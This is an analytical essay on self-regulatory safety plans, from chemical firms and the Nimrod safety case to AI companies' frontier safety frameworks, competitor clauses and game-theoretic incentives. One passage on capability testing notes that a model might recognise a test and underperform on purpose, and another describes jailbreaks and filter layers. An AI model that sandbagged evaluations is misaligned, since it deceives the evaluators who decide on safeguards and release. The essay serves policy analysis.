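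If the programme did reduce accidents, money may explain why it failed to reduce pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that a company with fewer accidents pays less for insurance and liability, and that it can prevent accidents partly by making managers more attentive. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment, and the law didn't limit several of the chemicals concerned.

### Plans written for the reader

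A firm may write its plan to satisfy whoever will read it instead of to find hazards. Obliging firms to follow their plans can make this worse, as Coglianese and Lazer show with an extension of their earlier example. Besides the 10 percent chance of a $1 million saving, the firm now sees a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a hazard that the regulator will make it spend $2 million to fix. The expected value of planning, before the cost of the exercise itself, is

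0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000.

A firm that would rather not look for hazards, but must by law write a safety plan, does best to write one that finds nothing expensive to fix. American meat inspectors reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001. They found significant violations at 44, and 42 of those had incomplete hazard analyses. Some of these gaps may reflect concealment, but incompetence could explain many of them equally well.

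The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows how such a document can fail. In September 2006 the patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a hot air duct. All 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence required a safety case for the Nimrod, and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had delivered it in 2004.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified. QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, approved the work without reading the reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the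 fire danger and prevented the loss.

This could happen if people began with the conclusion that the aircraft was safe and collected documents to support it, even if nobody hid a known danger. A reader who checked that every section was present might have accepted the result.

### Whether regulators can catch a paper plan

Defenders of self-written plans reply that the Nimrod lacked proper oversight. The Ministry of Defence both flew the aircraft and accepted its safety case. An outside regulator could have sent the case back, inspected the aircraft to see whether it matched the document, and used records of past fuel leaks to challenge the claim that fire was unlikely.

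That reply depends on what the regulator's staff know. American meat inspectors are present in every plant they oversee, but Coglianese and Lazer report that the inspectors could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was sound. Two large inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. Inspectors visited fish processors once a year, and about half the time the production line they had chosen to inspect wasn't running, so they read the records instead.

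Private auditors don't necessarily solve the problem, since the firm chooses and pays them. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covers 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and reports no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit, but a large one seems unlikely.

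The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging example. Its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects members' power stations. King and Lenox report that the Institute twice passed its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The inspectors understood reactors, and a station that ignored the inspectors risked losing its right to operate.

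Measuring results can also expose a weak plan. The US Department of Agriculture checks meat plants' hygiene plans and also tests their meat for *Salmonella*. A plant can't pass the laboratory test just by improving its paperwork. After the plans became compulsory, contamination fell by about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, though there was no comparison group to show whether the plans caused the fall.

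### What the more successful regimes had in common

| Regime | Must firms follow their plans? | Who checks? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State pollution-planning laws | Not in Massachusetts | Certified planners in Massachusetts; the public can read progress reports | Releases fell 30% more than elsewhere |
| American meat plans | Yes | Resident inspectors and laboratory tests | Less *Salmonella*; no comparison group |
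| Responsible Care before certification | Only as a condition of membership | The companies themselves | No benefit for pollution; probably fewer accidents |
| British offshore safety cases | Yes | The regulator, before and during operation, and independent specialists | No second Piper Alpha; no comparison group |

The regimes with better results had a legal duty to plan and some information about results that outsiders could see. Responsible Care had no such duty, and its one apparent success was in reducing accidents, which companies already had a financial reason to prevent. Advance approval and a duty to carry out the plan don't separate the successes from the failures, since American meat plants don't need advance approval and the Massachusetts law works without requiring companies to carry out their plans.

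The case for binding plans and strong penalties is much better where safety costs a firm more than it saves. The evidence from Massachusetts offers little reassurance about such cases, because it concerns projects that firms chose to carry out. Coglianese and Nash concluded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be society's main approach to environmental protection.

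### Evidence about very large accidents

The evidence is weakest for the accidents that matter most. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a report by an American expert committee, notes that rules are inherently difficult to assess when their main purpose is to prevent failures that are already rare.

Suppose that, without safety cases, British waters would have a disaster like Piper Alpha once every 25 years on average. The chance of having none in 30 years would be e^(−30/25), or about 30 percent. If safety cases halved the risk, the chance would be about 55 percent. Thirty years without a disaster is therefore less than twice as likely if safety cases halve the risk as if they do nothing. Even if they did nothing, there would be a 5 percent chance of going 75 years without one.

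Researchers can count smaller accidents instead, but those may have different causes. The Responsible Care study covered accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, a threshold far below the scale of Bhopal. The BP refinery at Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion there killed 15 workers in 2005, and American investigators concluded that this rate had misled managers about the danger. A refinery can prevent most falls and burns while its pressure systems deteriorate. Gas leaks are a better warning sign, because a leak that does not ignite may have the same causes as one that destroys a platform.

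## What AI companies' safety frameworks commit them to

Lord Cullen recommended the offshore safety case after investigating the Piper Alpha fire. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind AI companies plan for, so they base their safety frameworks on what a new model can do in tests. If the model can do something dangerous enough, the company is expected to have certain safeguards in place before releasing it, or in some cases before developing it further.

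### From one company to twelve

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed safety frameworks for AI companies in 2023. Anthropic published the first that September, setting out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

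A few days after Google DeepMind's announcement, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised that before the next summit, in February 2025, it would publish a framework defining the risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below an intolerable level. The companies would set their own thresholds, and the commitments included no penalty for breaking them.

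METR later counted twelve published frameworks. Since three companies already had theirs before Seoul, the summit can explain nine of them at most.

### How a framework works

An AI company may worry that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its framework begins with a capability threshold, an ability that would make the model too dangerous to release without extra protection. The threshold might be the ability to give real help to a biology graduate who has never worked with pathogens.

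The company then tests whether the model has that ability. In one kind of test, an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. Suppose 5 of 50 graduates can write a workable plan using only the internet, and 15 of another 50 can do it with the model's help. The model has tripled the success rate, but someone must still decide whether that is enough to cross the threshold, and whether being able to write a plan says much about being able to carry it out in a laboratory.

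A low score is also hard to interpret, because the testers may not have elicited the model's full ability. Anthropic's public list of the ways it fell short of its first policy (2026) includes leaving basic techniques out of some tests, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. A model might also recognise a test and underperform on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers this possibility in its chapter on weapons.

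If the model crosses the threshold, the company needs two kinds of safeguard. One kind stops customers from misusing the model. Anthropic's plan of October 2024 had four layers:

1. The company decides who may use the model with fewer restrictions.
2. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, read each request and answer as they appear and can block them.
3. Slower and more thorough classifiers look through the conversations afterwards.
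4. When someone finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the filters, engineers patch it.

The other kind of safeguard stops thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the safeguards are good enough. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who help choose its directors. The decision needs the approval of both bodies only if it relies heavily on the argument that rival models make the world dangerous anyway. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee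 can overrule them. Google's latest framework also describes its internal governance, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls that section thin.

Unlike the rules for offshore safety cases, Anthropic's policy doesn't require any outsider to agree before Anthropic releases a model. It requires an outside review of a risk assessment only when the trust asks for one, or when a model can automate AI research and the published assessment leaves out information that matters. Crossing a biology threshold doesn't trigger a review.

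The last part of a framework covers how the company may change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version and a list of the changes by the day it takes effect. Companies have often revised their frameworks.

### Help with biological weapons under three frameworks

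On December 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as its current policy. Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. In October, it tested Gemini 4 Argon against both kinds of threshold in that version.

OpenAI's position is less settled. Its current *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, dates from April of that year. Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way, but OpenAI was still classifying models under the Preparedness Framework in September. A separate OpenAI document matches the company's practices to new laws, and OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for that document.

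| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | "Tracked": it helps people with low to medium resources to cause significant but not severe harm | "High": it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| Higher threshold | It can replace one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | "Critical": it helps people with low to medium resources to cause severe harm | "Critical": it helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat with no human help |
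| Help compared with what? | The best AI models of 2023 (higher threshold only) | No generative AI at all | The tools available in 2021 |
| Response to the higher threshold | Existing protections, applied to more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers | Security that can stop insiders and non-state attackers, along with other safeguards | No further development until OpenAI has defined good enough safeguards |

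The labels are misleading because Google's critical level is closest to the lower thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI. All three concern people without exceptional skills or money. Google's tracked level covers smaller attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI reserve their higher thresholds for models that help experts design a new pathogen, and Google has no separate threshold for this. Someone might wrongly conclude that a model that reached "Critical" at Google was more dangerous than one that only reached "High" at OpenAI.

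Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, also describes an alert threshold just below each critical level. A model that reaches this threshold may reach the critical level before the next scheduled test.

How much a model helps someone make a weapon depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a novice has a 2 percent chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, a 10 percent chance with models already on the market and a 12 percent chance with a new model. The new model adds 10 percentage points compared with 2021, but only 2 compared with its rivals. A company that used the second comparison could release a series of slightly better models without any of them seeming to cross the threshold. Where the three companies state a comparison, they avoid this by choosing a fixed one. Countries that measure their climate targets against their own growth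 forecasts have no such fixed comparison.

The companies differ most in what happens at the higher threshold. Of the three, only OpenAI's rule requires a halt, and OpenAI can end the halt itself by defining adequate safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity, and described the stronger safeguards the model would have on release. Anthropic's policy recommends that a developer whose model reaches the higher threshold protect its weights at roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale by the think tank RAND, which means withstanding most attacks by the best state hackers. This is advice for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other developers don't.

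Google and Anthropic also disagree about how far security should guard against employees. Google raised its recommended security for weapons risks in April 2026 to cover insiders as well as outside criminals. Anthropic had narrowed its equivalent standard in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that a weapon was more likely to come from one of many users jailbreaking the model than from a stolen copy of it, and that few employees would be capable of the theft. Both positions are reasonable, but a regulator copying the best practice would have to decide which company was right.

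Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports how the company applied its thresholds to two versions of the same model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had crossed the lower biology threshold but not the higher one. It released Fable to the public with the same biology safeguards as the previous model, and gave Mythos, which has looser ones, only to customers it had vetted. The safeguards required for the public version therefore depended on Anthropic's own judgment of which thresholds the model had crossed.

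### A promise to check and a hope to read

Anthropic's policy commits the company to publishing "a Risk Report every 3-6 months." Anyone can check the publication dates to see whether it does. It published one report in February 2026 and another in August, so the next is due by February 2027.

The policy also recommends that the developer of a model past the lower biology threshold be able to make a strong argument that the model won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects its own models "to continuously meet" this standard, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. If someone found a jailbreak, Anthropic's expectation would have been wrong, but it wouldn't have broken a commitment. An outsider would also struggle to show that the argument had never been strong, because the policy doesn't define a strong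 argument.

Some firmly worded promises are still hard to check. Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. In August 2026, the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85 percent, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted to stop blocking harmless requests, and it continued to bar riskier work such as virology. Although users can see that the model refuses less often, they can't easily tell whether it has become easier to misuse.

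Even a non-binding goal is easier to judge when it has a deadline and a measure of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives one example. By January 2027, the company wanted an internal method of finding jailbreaks for its weapons filters that was at least as good as all the outsiders it pays for finding them. It tested an automated system against the jailbreaks that outsiders had found between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October. Outsiders can tell what Anthropic claims to have achieved, although Anthropic assessed the result itself.

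Anthropic's promises are generally firmer about procedure than about safety itself. About once a year, it must hire an outside firm to check whether it followed its main procedures. The firm doesn't assess the results, a limitation much like the one American meat inspectors had.

### SaferAI's assessment

The most detailed comparison of these documents comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria based on practice in older industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. It supports each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

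Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best mark any of the twelve had earned on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Best mark on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Which dangers the company looks for | 16% | 47% |
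| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it accepts and how it measures risk | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Its safeguards and how it monitors them | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would tolerate. A company could promise to keep the chance that its model contributes to an attack killing 1,000 people below 1 in 10,000 a year. It could then work out how much help the model may give a novice and what share of attempted jailbreaks its filters must stop. Most companies instead use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them, so nobody can tell whether their thresholds and safeguards are strict enough.

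Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for dangers that nobody has identified yet. Their frameworks start from a fixed list, usually weapons and cyberattacks, and set no thresholds, tests or safeguards for dangers not on the list.

These scores warrant some caution because they depend on judgment, and because Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They also accept that a young field will naturally fall short of industries with decades of practice. The scores describe the frameworks of 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework and Google has revised its own.

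### What copying could achieve

The best argument for letting companies write their own plans is that they will try different things and copy what works. The gap between 18 and 54 percent measures how much of that copying had yet to happen. For example, three companies might be scored on three criteria. The first scores 60, 10 and 0 percent, the second 0, 50 and 10, and the third 10, 0 and 40. Their averages are 23, 20 and 17 percent, but a company that copied the best practice on each criterion would average 50. Each company leads on one criterion and could learn from the others. The same applies to Anthropic, the actual leader, which scored 20 points below what it would have scored by adopting its peers' best practices.

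AI companies have twelve safety frameworks, which use different terms and thresholds. Unlike British listed companies, which had a single code to follow, they have no common default that they must explain departing from, so a company that ignores a rival's better practice doesn't have to mention it.

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow from other industries and wouldn't need new science, so difficulty doesn't fully explain it. The median score for having a senior executive who oversees risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Some companies may have had suitable people and not mentioned them, and others may not have wanted to give anyone the power to delay a product.

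If every company copied every leading practice, they would all still be 46 points short of SaferAI's standard. Copying would help least with measuring and limiting the danger, where even the best marks combined come to only 39 percent. To close the remaining gap, a company would have to do something none of its rivals had done, or a regulator would have to require it.

Companies can also copy weaker safety practices from their rivals. Several of the frameworks measure a model's risk relative to rival models, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

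### Documents and conduct

SaferAI's grades may not reflect how carefully companies act, because they are based on written frameworks. A careful company might write a vague framework because its lawyers insisted, and a careless one might hire someone to write an excellent framework and then ignore it. The Future of Life Institute's index partly avoids this problem by grading companies on more than their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues accept that documented commitments may not match practice, and the difference can be large, as it was with the Nimrod's safety case.

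Anthropic's experience gives the objection some support. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's classifiers for biological weapons had been off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors. Anthropic had the highest score, and these classifiers were among the main safeguards in its plan.

SaferAI's defenders can reply that a vague document leaves nothing to compare conduct with. Most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause keeps its promise whether it pauses or not, so even an investigator with full access couldn't find a breach. Anthropic's first policy, by contrast, required the company to test its models every three months. It was once three days late and had to admit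 it because the rule was precise. It then extended the interval to six months, so a precise promise, like a climate target with a penalty, can lead to an easier one later.

The missing filters are evidence for both sides. Outsiders learned about them from Anthropic's own Risk Report, and the policy requires those reports to describe any noteworthy departure from the safeguards the company had said it was using. A framework without that requirement might have scored lower, and the public might never have heard about the lapse. But the policy also lets trusted users bypass the classifiers, so a reader can't tell from the document alone whether Anthropic broke its rules. To determine that, someone would need access to the company's records and a clear definition of a trusted user.

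## How AI companies have revised their frameworks, and the part played by rivals

Anthropic introduced its looser rules for trusted users in October 2024, in the second version of its policy. It has now published nine versions. Most changes were small fixes, but in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. The main reason it gave was what other AI companies might do during a pause.

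### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a list of the changes since 2023.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced preset tests with a general argument that a model is far from each threshold; added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold; dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level one level in advance |
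| 2.2 | May 2025 | Left sophisticated insiders out of the security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Redefined the AI research threshold; added that Anthropic may consider pausing even where the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
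| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefined the AI research threshold again; guaranteed full risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

Anthropic's revisions to its policy went in different directions. For example, it gave its trustees more power in version 3.2 and let fewer employees read the full reports in version 3.4. The number of changes is not very informative, because the February 2026 rewrite mattered more than all the others.

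### The promise to pause and its escape clause

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards were not ready in time, whatever its rivals did.

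Anthropic's policy had always contained an exception, which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund traced through the early versions in their analysis of the rewrite for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a situation in which a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence.

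The second version extended the exception from emergencies to ordinary competition. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. From the second version on, every commitment in the policy was conditional in principle.

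People still disagree about how firm the promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, calls it an implied commitment, while others argue it was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. GovAI's authors think the company gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several of its earlier promises moved to the second list, including one to protect its most dangerous models against theft by state hackers.

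Anthropic also raised the threshold at which its duties on AI research begin. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to show that it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 has only a higher threshold, for AI that roughly doubles the speed of AI progress. Once that threshold is crossed, Anthropic must pursue certain safety goals but no longer has to show that the risks are acceptable. Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks without explanation.

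In exchange, Anthropic added Risk Reports, a public roadmap of safety goals and a limited form of outside review. The reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which matters because a model can do harm before the company sells it. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks rivals already create, it must use the report to compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

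Outside reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. A review is required only in narrow circumstances, but Anthropic has allowed at least one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

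Readers can check only some of METR's grounds for these conclusions. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. Competition therefore limits what the public can learn about the risks, and Anthropic also gives it as a reason for weaker promises.

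### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast development goes, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", but it changed the policy because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

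The thresholds also turned out to be vague. Anthropic explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and rivals to act, but it was too unsure of its results to make a strong case.

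Anthropic could not have met its most ambitious standards alone. RAND describes the highest level on its security scale as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to achieve, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

A GovAI paper also reports an argument about honesty. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold can force a company to pause, the company has a reason not to declare it. Similarly, a chemical firm has a reason not to look for hazards it would have to fix.

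Events in November 2026 give this argument some support. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing Anthropic made before selling shares to the public, in which it announced that it had met the AI research threshold. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. It was therefore willing to declare the threshold met once doing so no longer led to a pause. But a company that sells shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks, so the new policy may not be why Anthropic made the declaration.

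A sceptic might also object that Anthropic had redefined this threshold twice since April. The policy defines double the usual rate of progress as two years' worth of progress in one year, so AI systems that normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year would have to improve by a factor of 81. In July Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools only made up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI tools, and the tools doubled it back to that rate, the threshold would not apply.

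That reading makes the threshold harder to reach, but the change probably wasn't an attempt to avoid it, because Anthropic declared four months later that it had met the threshold.

### The case against dropping the promise

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first and became more positive as they studied it. They still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking that public promise would have attracted scrutiny, and perhaps the attention of regulators. Anthropic wouldn't face the same reaction if it described the risk as unacceptable in a Risk Report and then justified releasing the model anyway.

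A pause would also have been a credible warning, because a company that stops work loses money. Losing that warning worried Williams and Freund less than it worried other critics, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

Their most persuasive criticism is that Anthropic could have made some promises regardless of what its rivals did, such as committing to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board's approval before releasing any model above a set capability level. Neither would cost much or put Anthropic far behind its competitors, so competition doesn't explain why they are missing.

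Williams and Freund also argued that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. It has since pushed harder. In November 2026, its chief executive proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside AI companies, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself.

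Williams and Freund defend the rewrite by describing three options that Anthropic had. It could have left the promise in place and honoured it, at the risk of falling behind. It could have left the promise in place and used the escape clause, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its own models added little to the danger. Or it could have dropped the promise and said why. They prefer the last because they think honesty is better than keeping a commitment that the company won't follow.

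Anthropic could also have promised to pause for a limited time, an option between stopping for as long as necessary and making no commitment to stop. A promise of up to six weeks, say, would have been much less burdensome than an open-ended one and would still have given engineers time to repair a safeguard, though not if the repair took a year.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

A competitor clause in a safety framework makes a company's standard depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced one in April 2025, six months after Anthropic broadened its escape clause. OpenAI's clause allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

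OpenAI attached four conditions to the adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably more protective than the rival's.

Under the current clause in Appendix A of its policy, by contrast, Anthropic starts with its own plan, which is less demanding than its recommendations for the industry, and promises to do more in certain circumstances.

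| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The full requirements of its framework | Its own plan |
| What changes the standard | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Anthropic has a clear lead, or every relevant rival has strong safeguards |
| How the standard changes | OpenAI may lower it | Anthropic must raise it, and delay development or release if necessary |
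| What happens without evidence about rivals | The full requirements remain | Anthropic's own plan remains |

According to GovAI, Anthropic's earlier policy resembled OpenAI's. Anthropic started with demanding safeguards and could lower them if others didn't have similar ones. Version 3.0 reversed the default, so Anthropic now needs evidence to tighten its safeguards rather than to loosen them.

The two circumstances in the table apply only to models that cross the AI research threshold, so a model that could help make a biological weapon doesn't trigger either commitment unless it also crosses that threshold. Appendix A has a third commitment without this restriction. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival's safeguard is significantly better than its own, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match that safeguard, though it won't necessarily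 delay a model to do so. GovAI's researchers welcome this commitment because it could help good practice spread, although it leaves out safeguards that would cost Anthropic more than they cost the rival.

Anthropic's declaration in November probably didn't trigger the stronger commitments. According to Zinner, the company didn't consider its newest released model to have crossed the threshold, though it was uncertain. Even if a future model soon crosses it, the commitments would apply only if Anthropic had either clear evidence that no rival was close behind or strong evidence that every relevant rival could show its models were safe. On the first condition, Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

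The more rivals there are, the less likely it is that all of them will provide strong evidence. If there are four, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all four will is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. Even one careless rival frees Anthropic from its stronger commitment, and OpenAI can consider weakening its requirements after one careless release by a rival.

### A game between two companies

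A simple game shows why the default matters. Two AI companies each choose between strict safeguards, which take time and money, and lax ones. The table gives one company's payoff, which includes its profits, reputation and own interest in avoiding a disaster. The rival faces the same payoffs.

| | The rival is strict | The rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| The company is strict | 4 | 0 |
| The company is lax | 3 | 2 |

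The company does better to match its rival, since being strict gets it 4 rather than 3 if the rival is strict, and being lax gets it 2 rather than 0 if the rival is lax. So there are two stable outcomes, both strict or both lax, where neither company gains by changing alone, though both would prefer to be strict together.

They may fail to get there because neither knows what the other will do. If the company thinks that its rival is strict with probability *p*, strict safeguards earn it 4*p* on average, and lax ones earn it

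3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

Strict safeguards are therefore better only if *p* is more than two thirds. A company that is 60 percent sure its rival will be strict would still do better with lax safeguards, which have an expected payoff of 2.6, compared with 2.4 for strict ones.

Suppose each company follows a rule. One rule is "strict unless the rival is lax", which is close to OpenAI's clause. Another is "lax until the rival is shown to be strict", which is closer to Anthropic's. Each company starts with its rule's default, strict or lax, and then responds to what it sees its rival do.

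| Defaults | Each can see what the other does | Neither can see |
|---|---|---|
| Both begin strict | Both stay strict and earn 4 | Both stay strict and earn 4 |
| One begins strict, the other lax | Depends on which one reacts first | The strict one earns 0 and the lax one 3 |
| Both begin lax | Both stay lax and earn 2 | Both stay lax and earn 2 |

If both companies start with lax safeguards, even perfect information about each other doesn't make them stricter. Each sees that its rival is lax and stays lax too. One would have to become strict first, but under the rule, each waits for the other.

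When one company is strict and the other lax, the result depends on which reacts first. If the lax company copies its rival's safeguards before the rival gives up, both end up strict, but if the strict company gives up first, both end up lax. If they react at the same moment, they keep swapping places, and each averages 1.5, which is worse than if both had been lax throughout.

When neither company can see the other, the strict one can earn 0 indefinitely without knowing it. This is close to what Anthropic fears. A company that starts lax and can't see its rival always earns at least 2. But if both start lax, each earns 2 when it could have earned 4.

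The real clauses are less extreme than the two rules. Anthropic's own plan includes the weapons safeguards it already has, and OpenAI has promised to adjust its requirements only within limits. Companies can also talk to each other. In this game, two companies that began lax could agree to become strict on the same day, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement. Each would only need a reliable way to check that the other was keeping it.

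### When a lax company gains more

Suppose instead that a lax company facing a strict rival earns 5, perhaps because customers flock to whichever new model comes out first. The other payoffs stay the same.

| | The rival is strict | The rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| The company is strict | 4 | 0 |
| The company is lax | 5 | 2 |

The company now does better by being lax, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the only stable outcome is for both to be lax, although each would earn more if both were strict.

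A company now gains most from being lax when its rival is strict, so being certain that the rival is strict no longer helps. If two companies begin strict and neither can see what the other is doing, each has a reason to relax its safeguards in secret, because doing so would raise its payoff from 4 to 5. In the first game, the same move would have lowered its payoff by 1.

If the companies can see each other and expect to compete for many rounds, they may stay strict. A company that relaxes gains 1 in the first round, but its rival then relaxes too, and the company earns 2 instead of 4 in every later round. If *d* is how much it values each round compared with the one before, staying strict pays when

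2*d*/(1 − *d*) > 1,

which means when *d* is more than one third. Most businesses care that much about the future. A company that expects the next model to decide the whole race might not.

In this version, a company that begins lax also has less reason to keep its promise to match a strict rival. Once the rival is shown to be strict, matching it leaves the company worse off by 1, so the company will be tempted to find the evidence unconvincing. Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence about its rivals is strong enough. A penalty of more than 1 for being lax would restore the company's incentive to match a strict rival, but someone else would have to impose it.

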